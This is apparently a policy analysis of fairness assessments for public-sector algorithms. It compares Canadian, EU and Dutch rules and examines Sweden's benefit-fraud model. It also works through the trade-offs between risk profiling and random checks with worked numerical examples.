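Testing whether a model treats ethnic groups or disabled people differently requires knowing who belongs to which group. European data protection law generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity, health and some other sensitive subjects. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who could process such data if they had no other way to detect and correct bias. The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that a new Article 4a extends this exception beyond those providers.

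The exception carries its own risks, because officials could use a file that records every claimant's ethnicity for other purposes. Dutch officials did search benefit records by nationality. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies recommended in January 2026, while the amendment was still a proposal, that processing such data continue to be allowed only when strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards.

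The change is still welcome, because an agency that may not look at ethnicity cannot find differences between ethnic groups. But an agency that is allowed to use the data may not have it. Britain's benefits department could use claimants' answers about race and disability, but too few claimants had answered. An agency without such records could ask a sample of applicants to volunteer this information, or ask the national statistics office to match the model's scores with the office's own data and return only totals. The second method would keep individual claimants' ethnicity out of the agency's files.

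### A housing model under both sets of rules

A hypothetical housing agency has 2,000 applicants and 200 homes. It wants to house the people most likely to become homeless, so a model ranks applicants by that risk. The developers had no complete record of who had become homeless, so they used the closest available measure, whether someone entered a shelter within a year, as the label.

The applicants come from two groups of 1,000, and in each group 100 people would lose their homes. In the first group, 80 of the 100 would go to a shelter. In the second, which includes many recent immigrants, 40 would go to a shelter and 60 would sleep on relatives' floors. A model that predicts shelter use perfectly gives the first group an average risk of 8% and the second 4%. If the agency divides the homes in proportion to predicted risk, the first group gets 133 and the second 67, although both groups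 have the same need.

In Canada, a city or province would normally run such an agency, so the directive would not apply. Suppose a federal department runs it instead. The department completes the questionnaire and gets 92 points, or 54%, which puts the model in Level III. But it has documented its safeguards well and earned 62 of the 75 points for them, so it deducts 15% from its score. That leaves 78 points, or 46%, and moves the model down to Level II. The label is just as wrong as before, but the model can now allocate homes without a person making the final decision, and the head of the department doesn't have to approve its use.

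The compulsory bias test might miss the problem, because the predictions would match the shelter records for both groups. The peer reviewer is more likely to find it, at least if she asks why shelter use was chosen as the measure of homelessness. Whoever analyses the effects on different groups is also more likely to find it, because under the draft directive, that analysis should identify missing data.

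In the EU, the Act would cover the agency even if a city ran it. The agency might object that the model doesn't evaluate eligibility, since it ranks people whom staff have already found eligible. This objection would probably fail, because the Act's preamble mentions housing assistance among essential services and the ranking in effect determines which people the agency grants homes to.

The provider would then have to look for gaps in its data, and the shelter records have an obvious one. The agency would have to name the groups at risk of harm. A caseworker who knows that immigrant families tend to stay with relatives could point this out if asked. But Article 27 does not require the agency to measure the difference, for instance by phoning a random sample of past applicants to ask where they slept.

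The two regimes also differ in who sees the assessment and what happens next. The Canadian column is again based on Level II and the 2024 draft.

| | Canada | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check before launch | An expert reviews the model | None required, but the supervisory authority receives the results |
| What the public can read | The completed questionnaire, and the expert's review or a summary | A summary in the EU database |
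| An applicant refused a home | Receives the main factors automatically | Can ask for an explanation |
| If the assessment finds a serious risk | The department can launch with its own official's approval | The agency can launch if it has planned how to respond |

Canada's rules provide more openness, while the EU's cover many more of the bodies that allocate homes. Under both, the agency can still decide to give homes to people about to lose theirs rather than to those who have waited longest. This is reasonable because the choice is political, but an assessment that takes the aim as given is unlikely to prompt debate about it.

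### Agencies that assess themselves

The official responsible for a Canadian programme is also responsible for its assessment, and presumably wants the system to go ahead. The EU's rules have the same weakness. A public body writes its own rights assessment, and the provider of a benefit system can certify by itself that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Self-assessment has some advantages. Staff know the data and the clients better than an outsider would, and they are the ones who can change the design while changes are still easy to make. But self-assessment becomes a problem when nobody independent checks their answers.

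Canada's peer review is meant to provide that test. Reviewers can come from universities, trade unions, advocacy groups or another federal department, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends including people from affected groups where possible. The Government of Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* describes how data scientists at the foreign ministry reviewed an immigration department model that approves the eligibility of some work permit applicants. They worked from documents that the immigration department supplied, including its own impact assessment, analysis of effects on different groups and plan for monitoring the model.

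A review like this can catch a badly chosen label or a missing safeguard, but it is less likely to discover that the documents are wrong. Canada could make the check more demanding by letting peer reviewers write tests for departments to run on the real data, as journalists did in Amsterdam.

The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* go further than either regime, though they are a proposal without legal force. They include an expert audit, public participation, a supervisory authority and a way to complain. These requirements seem proportionate for a model used to decide who gets a home, but they would be slow and expensive for a tool that sorts the post.

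### Whether the forms change anything

A department can answer all 106 questions honestly and still build the system it had planned. Das and colleagues fear that public AI registers will turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". They found that many entries in Canada's register mention no uncertainty, even for systems that classify people or documents, and that entries rarely explain how staff learn to recognise mistakes. These findings raise concerns about this sort of paperwork, but they are weak evidence about impact assessments, because the study examined the register's short descriptions, which officials had put together from other documents, and did not look at how any system worked in practice.

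The Netherlands has tried to avoid box-ticking by building its rights assessment, known by the Dutch initials IAMA, around discussion. The Government of the Netherlands (2022) describes it as a tool for discussion and decision-making. Its four parts bring together lawyers, data scientists, managers and staff who know the field. This design is promising because the person who knows that a label is misleading is often not the one who fills in the form. However, the legal adviser and the project leader are involved in all four parts, while citizen panels and interest groups are involved in only one. The client who commissioned the system is primarily responsible for carrying out the assessment.

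Dutch public bodies have tried the IAMA on real projects. Such trials can show whether participants find the discussion useful and how long it takes, but not whether the finished systems treat people more equally, because nobody knows how the same systems would have turned out without the IAMA. The most telling case so far is Amsterdam's welfare model, which went through a human rights assessment and was still biased in its live pilot.

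Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Canadian departments complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of the design phase and before launch. If they published both versions, researchers could count how often departments changed the features, the label or the level of human involvement between the two, and how many projects they abandoned. If departments hardly changed anything, that would strongly suggest that they treat the assessment as a formality. It is reasonable to believe that assessments sometimes prevent harm, since they force departments to write down things they might never have considered, but without such figures the size of the effect is unknown.

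### Simple rules that are not AI

The AI Act applies only to AI, and it defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy (CMS, *Guide on AI Omnibus*, 2026). The system must also infer from its input how to produce an output. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

This exclusion matters because some of the most harmful systems have been simple. The Act would probably not cover the Dutch student grant profile, a short list of hand-picked criteria, despite its discriminatory effect. It would almost certainly cover the Dutch childcare model, which learned from past cases. It probably also covers Austria's formula for job seekers, which based its points on past cases, but an agency could dispute this because the statistical method is so basic.

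An agency could even avoid the Act by having staff copy a model's main patterns into a list of rules. Equality and data protection law would still apply to the list, but the agency would not need an Article 27 assessment or an entry in the EU database.

Canada's directive deals with this much better. A federal version of the student profile would need an assessment, because its designers used their own judgement to decide who looked suspicious. But the exception for clear legal rules leaves a gap. South Africa set its limit on monthly bank deposits in public regulations, so under Canada's guide, software that applied such a limit might not need an assessment, even if it counted a sister's gift as income.

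## The Dutch proposal to replace risk profiles with random checks

Canada and the EU let an agency use a risk profile once it has examined the possible harm. *Principes voor profilering* (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, 2026), published on 7 May, proposes that Dutch agencies choose people to check at random, and use risk profiles only if they can prove that they need them. The State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which published it, is an advisory body that the government set up in 2022 for four years, partly because of the childcare benefits scandal.

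The Commission's original task was to consider whether the state should ban the use of ethnicity in fighting fraud, and whether profiles could use race and nationality only to protect or support people. It chose to ask a broader question, whether profiling is appropriate at all for a government that wants to prevent discrimination.

### What the Commission means by profiling

The Commission defines *data-driven profiling* as selecting and categorising people or groups by shared characteristics or behaviour derived from data. Agencies typically use it to decide whom to check when they have no concrete suspicion about anyone. The definition doesn't require machine learning, so it covers both the childcare model and the student grant profile, which had three hand-picked criteria. This avoids the gap in the EU's AI Act for rules written by people.

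A caseworker who follows up a tip about one claimant is presumably not profiling. It is less clear whether the definition covers a program that compares the wage on a form with the wage in the tax records. A mismatch is a fact about one person's claim, so it would make sense to keep such programs. But the Commission concedes that profiling is hard to define precisely, and an agency told to stop profiling would need to know exactly which programs to switch off.

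The Commission still wants agencies to collect data about ethnicity or sex, with people's consent, to find out where inequality exists.

### Law, democracy and results

The Commission applies three tests from the Dutch Council for Public Administration. They concern the rule of law, democratic legitimacy, and good governance, which here means whether a policy works and is worth its cost.

Under the rule of law, the state must treat people equally and let them defend themselves. No single Dutch law governs profiling, so agencies largely judge for themselves whether they comply with privacy and equality law. Self-assessment failed at the probation service, which used a tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk that offenders would reoffend. The service received warnings in 2020 that the tool might discriminate, but took no concrete action. In February 2026 the justice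 inspectorate reported software errors, outdated figures and proxies for migration background, and concluded that the ban on discrimination prohibited the tool. The service immediately stopped using it.

The Commission also worries that several agencies may profile the same people. Suppose five agencies each independently check 2% of one group and 4% of another every year. A person's chance of being checked by at least two agencies in a year is about 0.4% in the first group and 1.5% in the second. The difference between the groups is twofold at each agency but nearly fourfold for these repeat checks, even though each agency might consider its own difference acceptable.

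The Commission's objection about democratic legitimacy is that officials present profiling as a technical matter when it is a political choice. People often don't know that an agency has profiled them, and the public algorithm register is incomplete. In March 2026 agencies had classed only 38 of the 1,392 algorithms in the register as high-risk AI. Some of the others may be harmless tools for sorting email, but agencies classify their own algorithms and have a reason to choose a lower category.

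On good governance, the Commission finds that agencies often can't show that their profiles work, or have not seriously considered alternatives. It also thinks they define success too narrowly, because a profile that finds more violations might not make people follow the rules.

### The argument and its weakest premise

The Commission does not lay out its case as a formal argument, but it comes down to this:

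1. The state must treat like cases alike, unless different treatment is a suitable and necessary means to a legitimate aim.
2. Profiling treats people differently without concrete suspicion, and often burdens groups that are already disadvantaged.
3. Agencies often have not shown that their profiles are effective or necessary.
4. Existing safeguards do not reliably prevent or correct discrimination.
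5. Random checks, or checks of everyone, can replace profiling with less risk of discrimination.
6. So agencies should stop profiling, and resume only if they can justify it.

The first premise is established law. The Dutch cases support the second well, but we know about them because something went wrong, so they can't show what share of all profiles discriminates. The third does not prove that profiles are ineffective, but the state has to justify unequal treatment, so missing evidence counts against the agency. OxRec is a strong example of the fourth.

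The fifth premise is the weakest. Random selection carries less risk of discrimination, but whether it can replace profiling depends on how many errors an agency would miss and how many more people it would have to check.

### The conditions for a return

NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) described the proposal as a temporary halt until safeguards are in place. The Commission's own text is stricter, calling for an end to current and planned uses and treating any return as an exception that the government would have to justify.

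Before profiling again, an agency would have to document publicly that a profile is necessary and proportionate, and confirm through testing that it does not discriminate directly or indirectly. This duty would cover the decision to profile, the profile's design and its daily use. The agency would also have to involve the people affected and keep monitoring the results. A central supervisor would review each profile in advance and consider the combined effect of several agencies' profiles, which no single agency can assess. Central review would improve on the self-assessment that Canada and the EU mostly rely on.

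The condition on indirect discrimination could amount to a ban. Almost any useful profile will flag some groups more often than others. This is legally discrimination only if the agency lacks sufficient justification, and Dutch experts disagree about whether differences by race can be justified. In a working group drafting a national standard for profiling algorithms, the majority thought a justification was possible in theory, while Amnesty International and two other organisations argued that in practice none exists for government risk profiling.

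### The response in parliament

On 10 June 2026 Sandra Beckerman of the Socialist Party asked the lower house to back the proposal. Her motion, *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (2026), called on the government to carry out the report's recommendations. The interior minister, Pieter Heerma, called the motion premature. According to the debate record, Tweede Kamer's *Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten*, he said he took the warnings extremely seriously but could not yet promise to adopt every recommendation. The cabinet would reply to the earlier report together with the Commission's final report, which had appeared two days before the debate. Beckerman objected that her motion concerned the earlier report.

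The house rejected the motion on 16 June. Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten* (2026) lists six parties in favour: the Socialist Party, 50PLUS, PRO, Volt, the Party for the Animals and DENK. All the others voted against, including D66, the CDA and the VVD. Some may have wanted to wait for the cabinet's reply and a separate debate the house had already planned, so the vote does not show that a majority supports profiling. On the same day, the house adopted a milder motion asking the government to get as many public bodies as possible to use a voluntary discrimination test.

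According to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026), the final report repeated the call to stop. On 2 July, Heerma wrote in Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026) that he could not yet say when or in what form the cabinet would respond. He announced two smaller steps. The ministry is working out how to offer all public bodies a tool to test algorithms that the government's economic research bureau developed. It also expects to publish a draft law in the first half of 2027 that would extend the equal treatment act to government actions. The act currently covers an official's decision to select someone for a check only where it concerns race and social security.

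Heerma told the senate again on 10 July that the cabinet would answer both reports together (*Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). A senate committee discussed them with former members of the Commission on 29 September (Eerste Kamer, *Gesprek over tegengaan discriminatie en racisme*, 2026). The latest known update, from 14 October, still dealt with planning the response, and the Commission no longer exists to press for one (Ministerie van BZK, *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026*, 2026).

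### Two jobs for a random check

The first purpose of random checks is to spread the burden evenly. If an agency draws 1,000 names at random from 100,000 claimants, every claimant, including those who have done nothing wrong, has a 1% chance of being checked, whatever their sex, income or nationality.

Even random checks do not satisfy every measure of fairness. If 10% of one group's claims and 5% of another's contain errors, 90% of the checks in the first group and 95% in the second will find nothing wrong, so the false discovery rates differ, as they did in Amsterdam. But few people would call random checks unfair for that reason, because everyone has the same chance of being checked.

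Random checks can still affect some people more than others. A request for documents is harder to answer for someone who reads little Dutch, and a delayed payment does more harm to a family without savings. Random selection would have changed which families faced the rules that let officials reclaim a full year of childcare benefit over a small missing payment, but it would not have softened those rules.

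The second purpose of random checks is to reveal the true error rate in each group. Checking only the people a model flags can't do this because it misses errors among everyone else.

### What random checks revealed in Sweden

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency pays a temporary benefit to parents who miss work to care for a sick child. In 2017 it used a machine learning model to choose some recipients for investigation, and chose others at random. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* compares the two groups, in an analysis done with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. The agency had refused the journalists' requests for information for three years, but they got the data from its supervisory authority, ISF, which had used it for a critical report in 2018.

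The data cover 6,129 people, of whom the agency selected 1,047 at random and 5,082 with the model. For each application, the data show whether investigators found a mistake. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men. Yet the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often as men, and among people whose applications were correct, women were more than 1.7 times as likely as men to be flagged.

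Without the random sample, the agency could easily have concluded, wrongly, that women needed closer checks. Women made up about 56% of the sample, so with a selection rate 1.5 times as high as men's, they would make up about two thirds of the people the model picked. Most of the mistakes found in that group would then also be women's.

A sample of 1,047 people, about 590 women and 460 men, can't prove that the two rates were identical. If roughly a fifth of each group made mistakes, the margin of error for the difference would be about 5 percentage points. But even if the rates were 18% for men and 23% for women, the women's rate would be only 1.3 times the men's.

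The agency also can't blame the mathematical conflict that Amsterdam ran into, which arises only when base rates differ. Men and women had about the same base rate here, so a good model could in principle have treated them equally on every measure. The agency's model was slightly less accurate when it flagged women, and it missed more of the men who had made mistakes.

The results for other groups are more mixed. The model selected people with a foreign background almost 2.5 times as often as people with a Swedish background, and people without a degree 3.3 times as often as graduates. Its flags on people with a foreign background were 1.2 times as likely to be correct. This counts in the agency's favour, but people with a foreign background and people without a degree both made up a larger share of those flagged than of those who had made mistakes in the random sample.

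### The agency's objections

When ISF concluded in 2018 that the model did not meet the standard of equal treatment, the agency questioned whether ISF had used accepted tests. The agency did not dispute the journalists' later findings or method, but argued that being wrongly selected is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision.

This argument is weak. An investigator may eventually clear a parent, but people can go without money for food or rent during such investigations, according to Lighthouse Reports. The agency had also created its own procedure for checking that its models select groups fairly, which it would have had little reason to do if selection did no harm.

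That procedure is lenient. In its first step, a group fails only if its share among the people selected is at least double or at most half its share in the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Men's share could therefore fall from 44% in the random sample to just over 22% among the people selected, with about 3.5 times as many women as men selected, and the model would still pass. Groups that pass this step are not tested in the second, which examines how accurate the flags are. The journalists applied both steps to the 2017 data, and the model passed.

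The agency refused to release newer results because it thought they could help fraudsters. But a parent probably couldn't use the share of women among flagged people to avoid a check.

The figures describe a model that the agency has since withdrawn, and they can't show whether the disparities had changed after 2017. Sweden's data protection authority has closed its case.

Random checks can show how many applications contain mistakes but not why, a limit that the Swedish agency overlooked. The agency found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of a random sample of applications. It then counted every application with two or more such days as fraud, without establishing intent. By that definition, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. A four-day threshold would have reduced that share to just over 6%.

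### Are random checks as effective?

Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the Commission's work on profiling, makes the strongest claim for random checks. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam (UvA), he said research shows that random sampling is "just as effective, if not more effective". The Commission's report is more cautious, stating that evidence for profiling is often missing, especially evidence comparing it with random samples.

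One of the studies it cites is William Press's *To catch a terrorist* (2010), about ethnic profiling. The mathematics behind Press's argument can be shown with one terrorist among 1,000 travellers. Guards stop one traveller at a time, and may stop someone again whom they have already cleared. If traveller *i* is the terrorist with probability *pᵢ*, and the guards choose that traveller with probability *qᵢ* each time, the average number of stops they need is:

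Σ *pᵢ* / *qᵢ*

If the guards choose at random, every *qᵢ* is 1/1,000. The probabilities *pᵢ* add up to 1, so the sum of *pᵢ* / *qᵢ* is 1,000 stops. If they choose travellers exactly in proportion to their risk, each *pᵢ* / *qᵢ* equals 1, and the sum is again 1,000. This kind of profiling gains nothing over random selection, because the guards keep stopping the same innocent high-risk travellers.

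Even here, milder profiling works better than random selection. Suppose 100 of the travellers carry half the total risk, which makes each of them nine times as risky as each of the others. If the guards stop these 100 three times as often as the others, the average number of stops needed to find the offender falls to 800.

The result doesn't transfer well to benefits. An agency is looking for many incorrect claims, not one terrorist, and it can record whom it has already cleared. If it knows which claims are more likely to be wrong, checking those first will find more errors.

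The Commission also argues that profiling can weaken deterrence, because people who know that a profile ignores them may take more risks. It cites Bernard Harcourt's book *Against Prediction* and two studies of police searches. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 claimants, with 1,000 wrong claims in the first group and 500 in the second. An agency moves its checks to the first group. Wrong claims there fall to 900 but rise to 700 in the second group, so the total grows from 1,500 to 1,600 even though the agency catches more people. This could happen only if the second group reacts more strongly than the first. The argument also applies only to deliberate cheating, since people don't make more honest mistakes when they expect fewer checks.

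Agencies define effectiveness as the number of errors they find per check. The Swedish agency told the journalists that its models are more accurate than random selection, but its reported reply included no figure. Britain's benefits department says its advances model is about three times as effective as random selection. By this definition, the models probably are more effective than random checks, at least where agencies have compared them with a proper random sample. Agencies shouldn't assume that a model will be effective, though, because the one in Amsterdam's pilot hardly improved on caseworkers.

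### A thousand checks

Suppose 5% of claims contain an error, and a model's flags are three times as likely to be right as random checks.

| | Checks | Errors found | People checked whose claims were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Model | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |
| Random selection, to find as many errors as the model | 3,000 | 150 | 2,850 |
| Model, to find as many errors as 1,000 random checks | 333 | 50 | 283 |

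With 1,000 checks, the model finds 100 more errors than random selection and leads to checks on 100 fewer blameless people. This is a serious drawback of the Commission's proposal. An agency that switched to random checks would have to triple its checks or leave more errors undetected, including underpayments and errors that would later turn into debts.

The model can check fewer blameless people overall than random selection would, but more blameless women. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, their error rates are equal, and the model wrongly flags women 1.7 times as often as men, as in Sweden. Of the 850 blameless people the model checks, about 535 would be women and 315 would be men. Random selection would check 475 of each.

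But if the agency used the model to make fewer checks, both groups could benefit. With 333 checks, it would still find 50 errors, while checking about 178 blameless women and 105 blameless men instead of 475 of each. Women would still face more needless checks than men, but replacing the model with a lottery would increase needless checks for both. The Commission's argument is therefore much stronger against agencies that use a better model to catch more people than against those that use it to reduce checks.

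The calculation also assumes that the labels are correct. Random selection does not correct biased labels, so an agency needs a second, independent review of some decisions whichever method it uses.

### Combining the two

An agency can combine the two methods. If it used the model for 800 of the 1,000 checks and chose the other 200 at random, it would find about 130 errors, compared with 150 for the model alone, but it would also learn something about people the model never flags, as Britain's benefits department does.

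But two hundred random checks are too few to compare groups. To tell an error rate of 4% from one of 6%, an agency would need to check at least 900 randomly chosen people in each group, and many more to detect the difference reliably. A national agency could do this over a year or two, but a city might need to pool its results with others. A mixed design also leaves most of the unequal burden in place unless the agency changes the model when the random checks reveal a problem.

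Another possibility is a weighted lottery, in which anyone could be checked but people with higher scores would have a greater chance. This would reduce the difference between groups and still produce data on everyone. Officials would have to choose the weights carefully, because criteria that sound neutral can single out poor families. Dutch officials once treated the largest benefits as the riskiest, and those benefits went to the poorest families.

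The legal scholar Carolus Grütters suggested to the Commission that Dutch administrative law prescribe random samples by default. An agency could depart from them only by showing that random selection is impossible and that its own selection does not discriminate. The first condition seems too strict, since an agency can nearly always draw names at random. A better rule might require the agency to show how many more errors its profile finds than random checks do, and which groups receive the extra checks.

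The Commission's other alternative is to check everyone. This would suit simple facts that a computer can compare with existing records, but hardly investigations by staff. Sweden had about 978,000 applicants for its parental benefit in 2017, roughly 160 times the number of people in the investigated sample. Investigating all of them would treat them equally, but it would also subject every parent who had done nothing wrong to an investigation.

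A Dutch parliamentary motion listed by Tweede Kamer (2024) called for a thorough study of discrimination under both random sampling and risk selection. An agency could compare the two methods directly by randomly assigning each check to one of them for a year. It would then publish, for each group, how many errors each method found, how many blameless people it checked and how long their payments were delayed.
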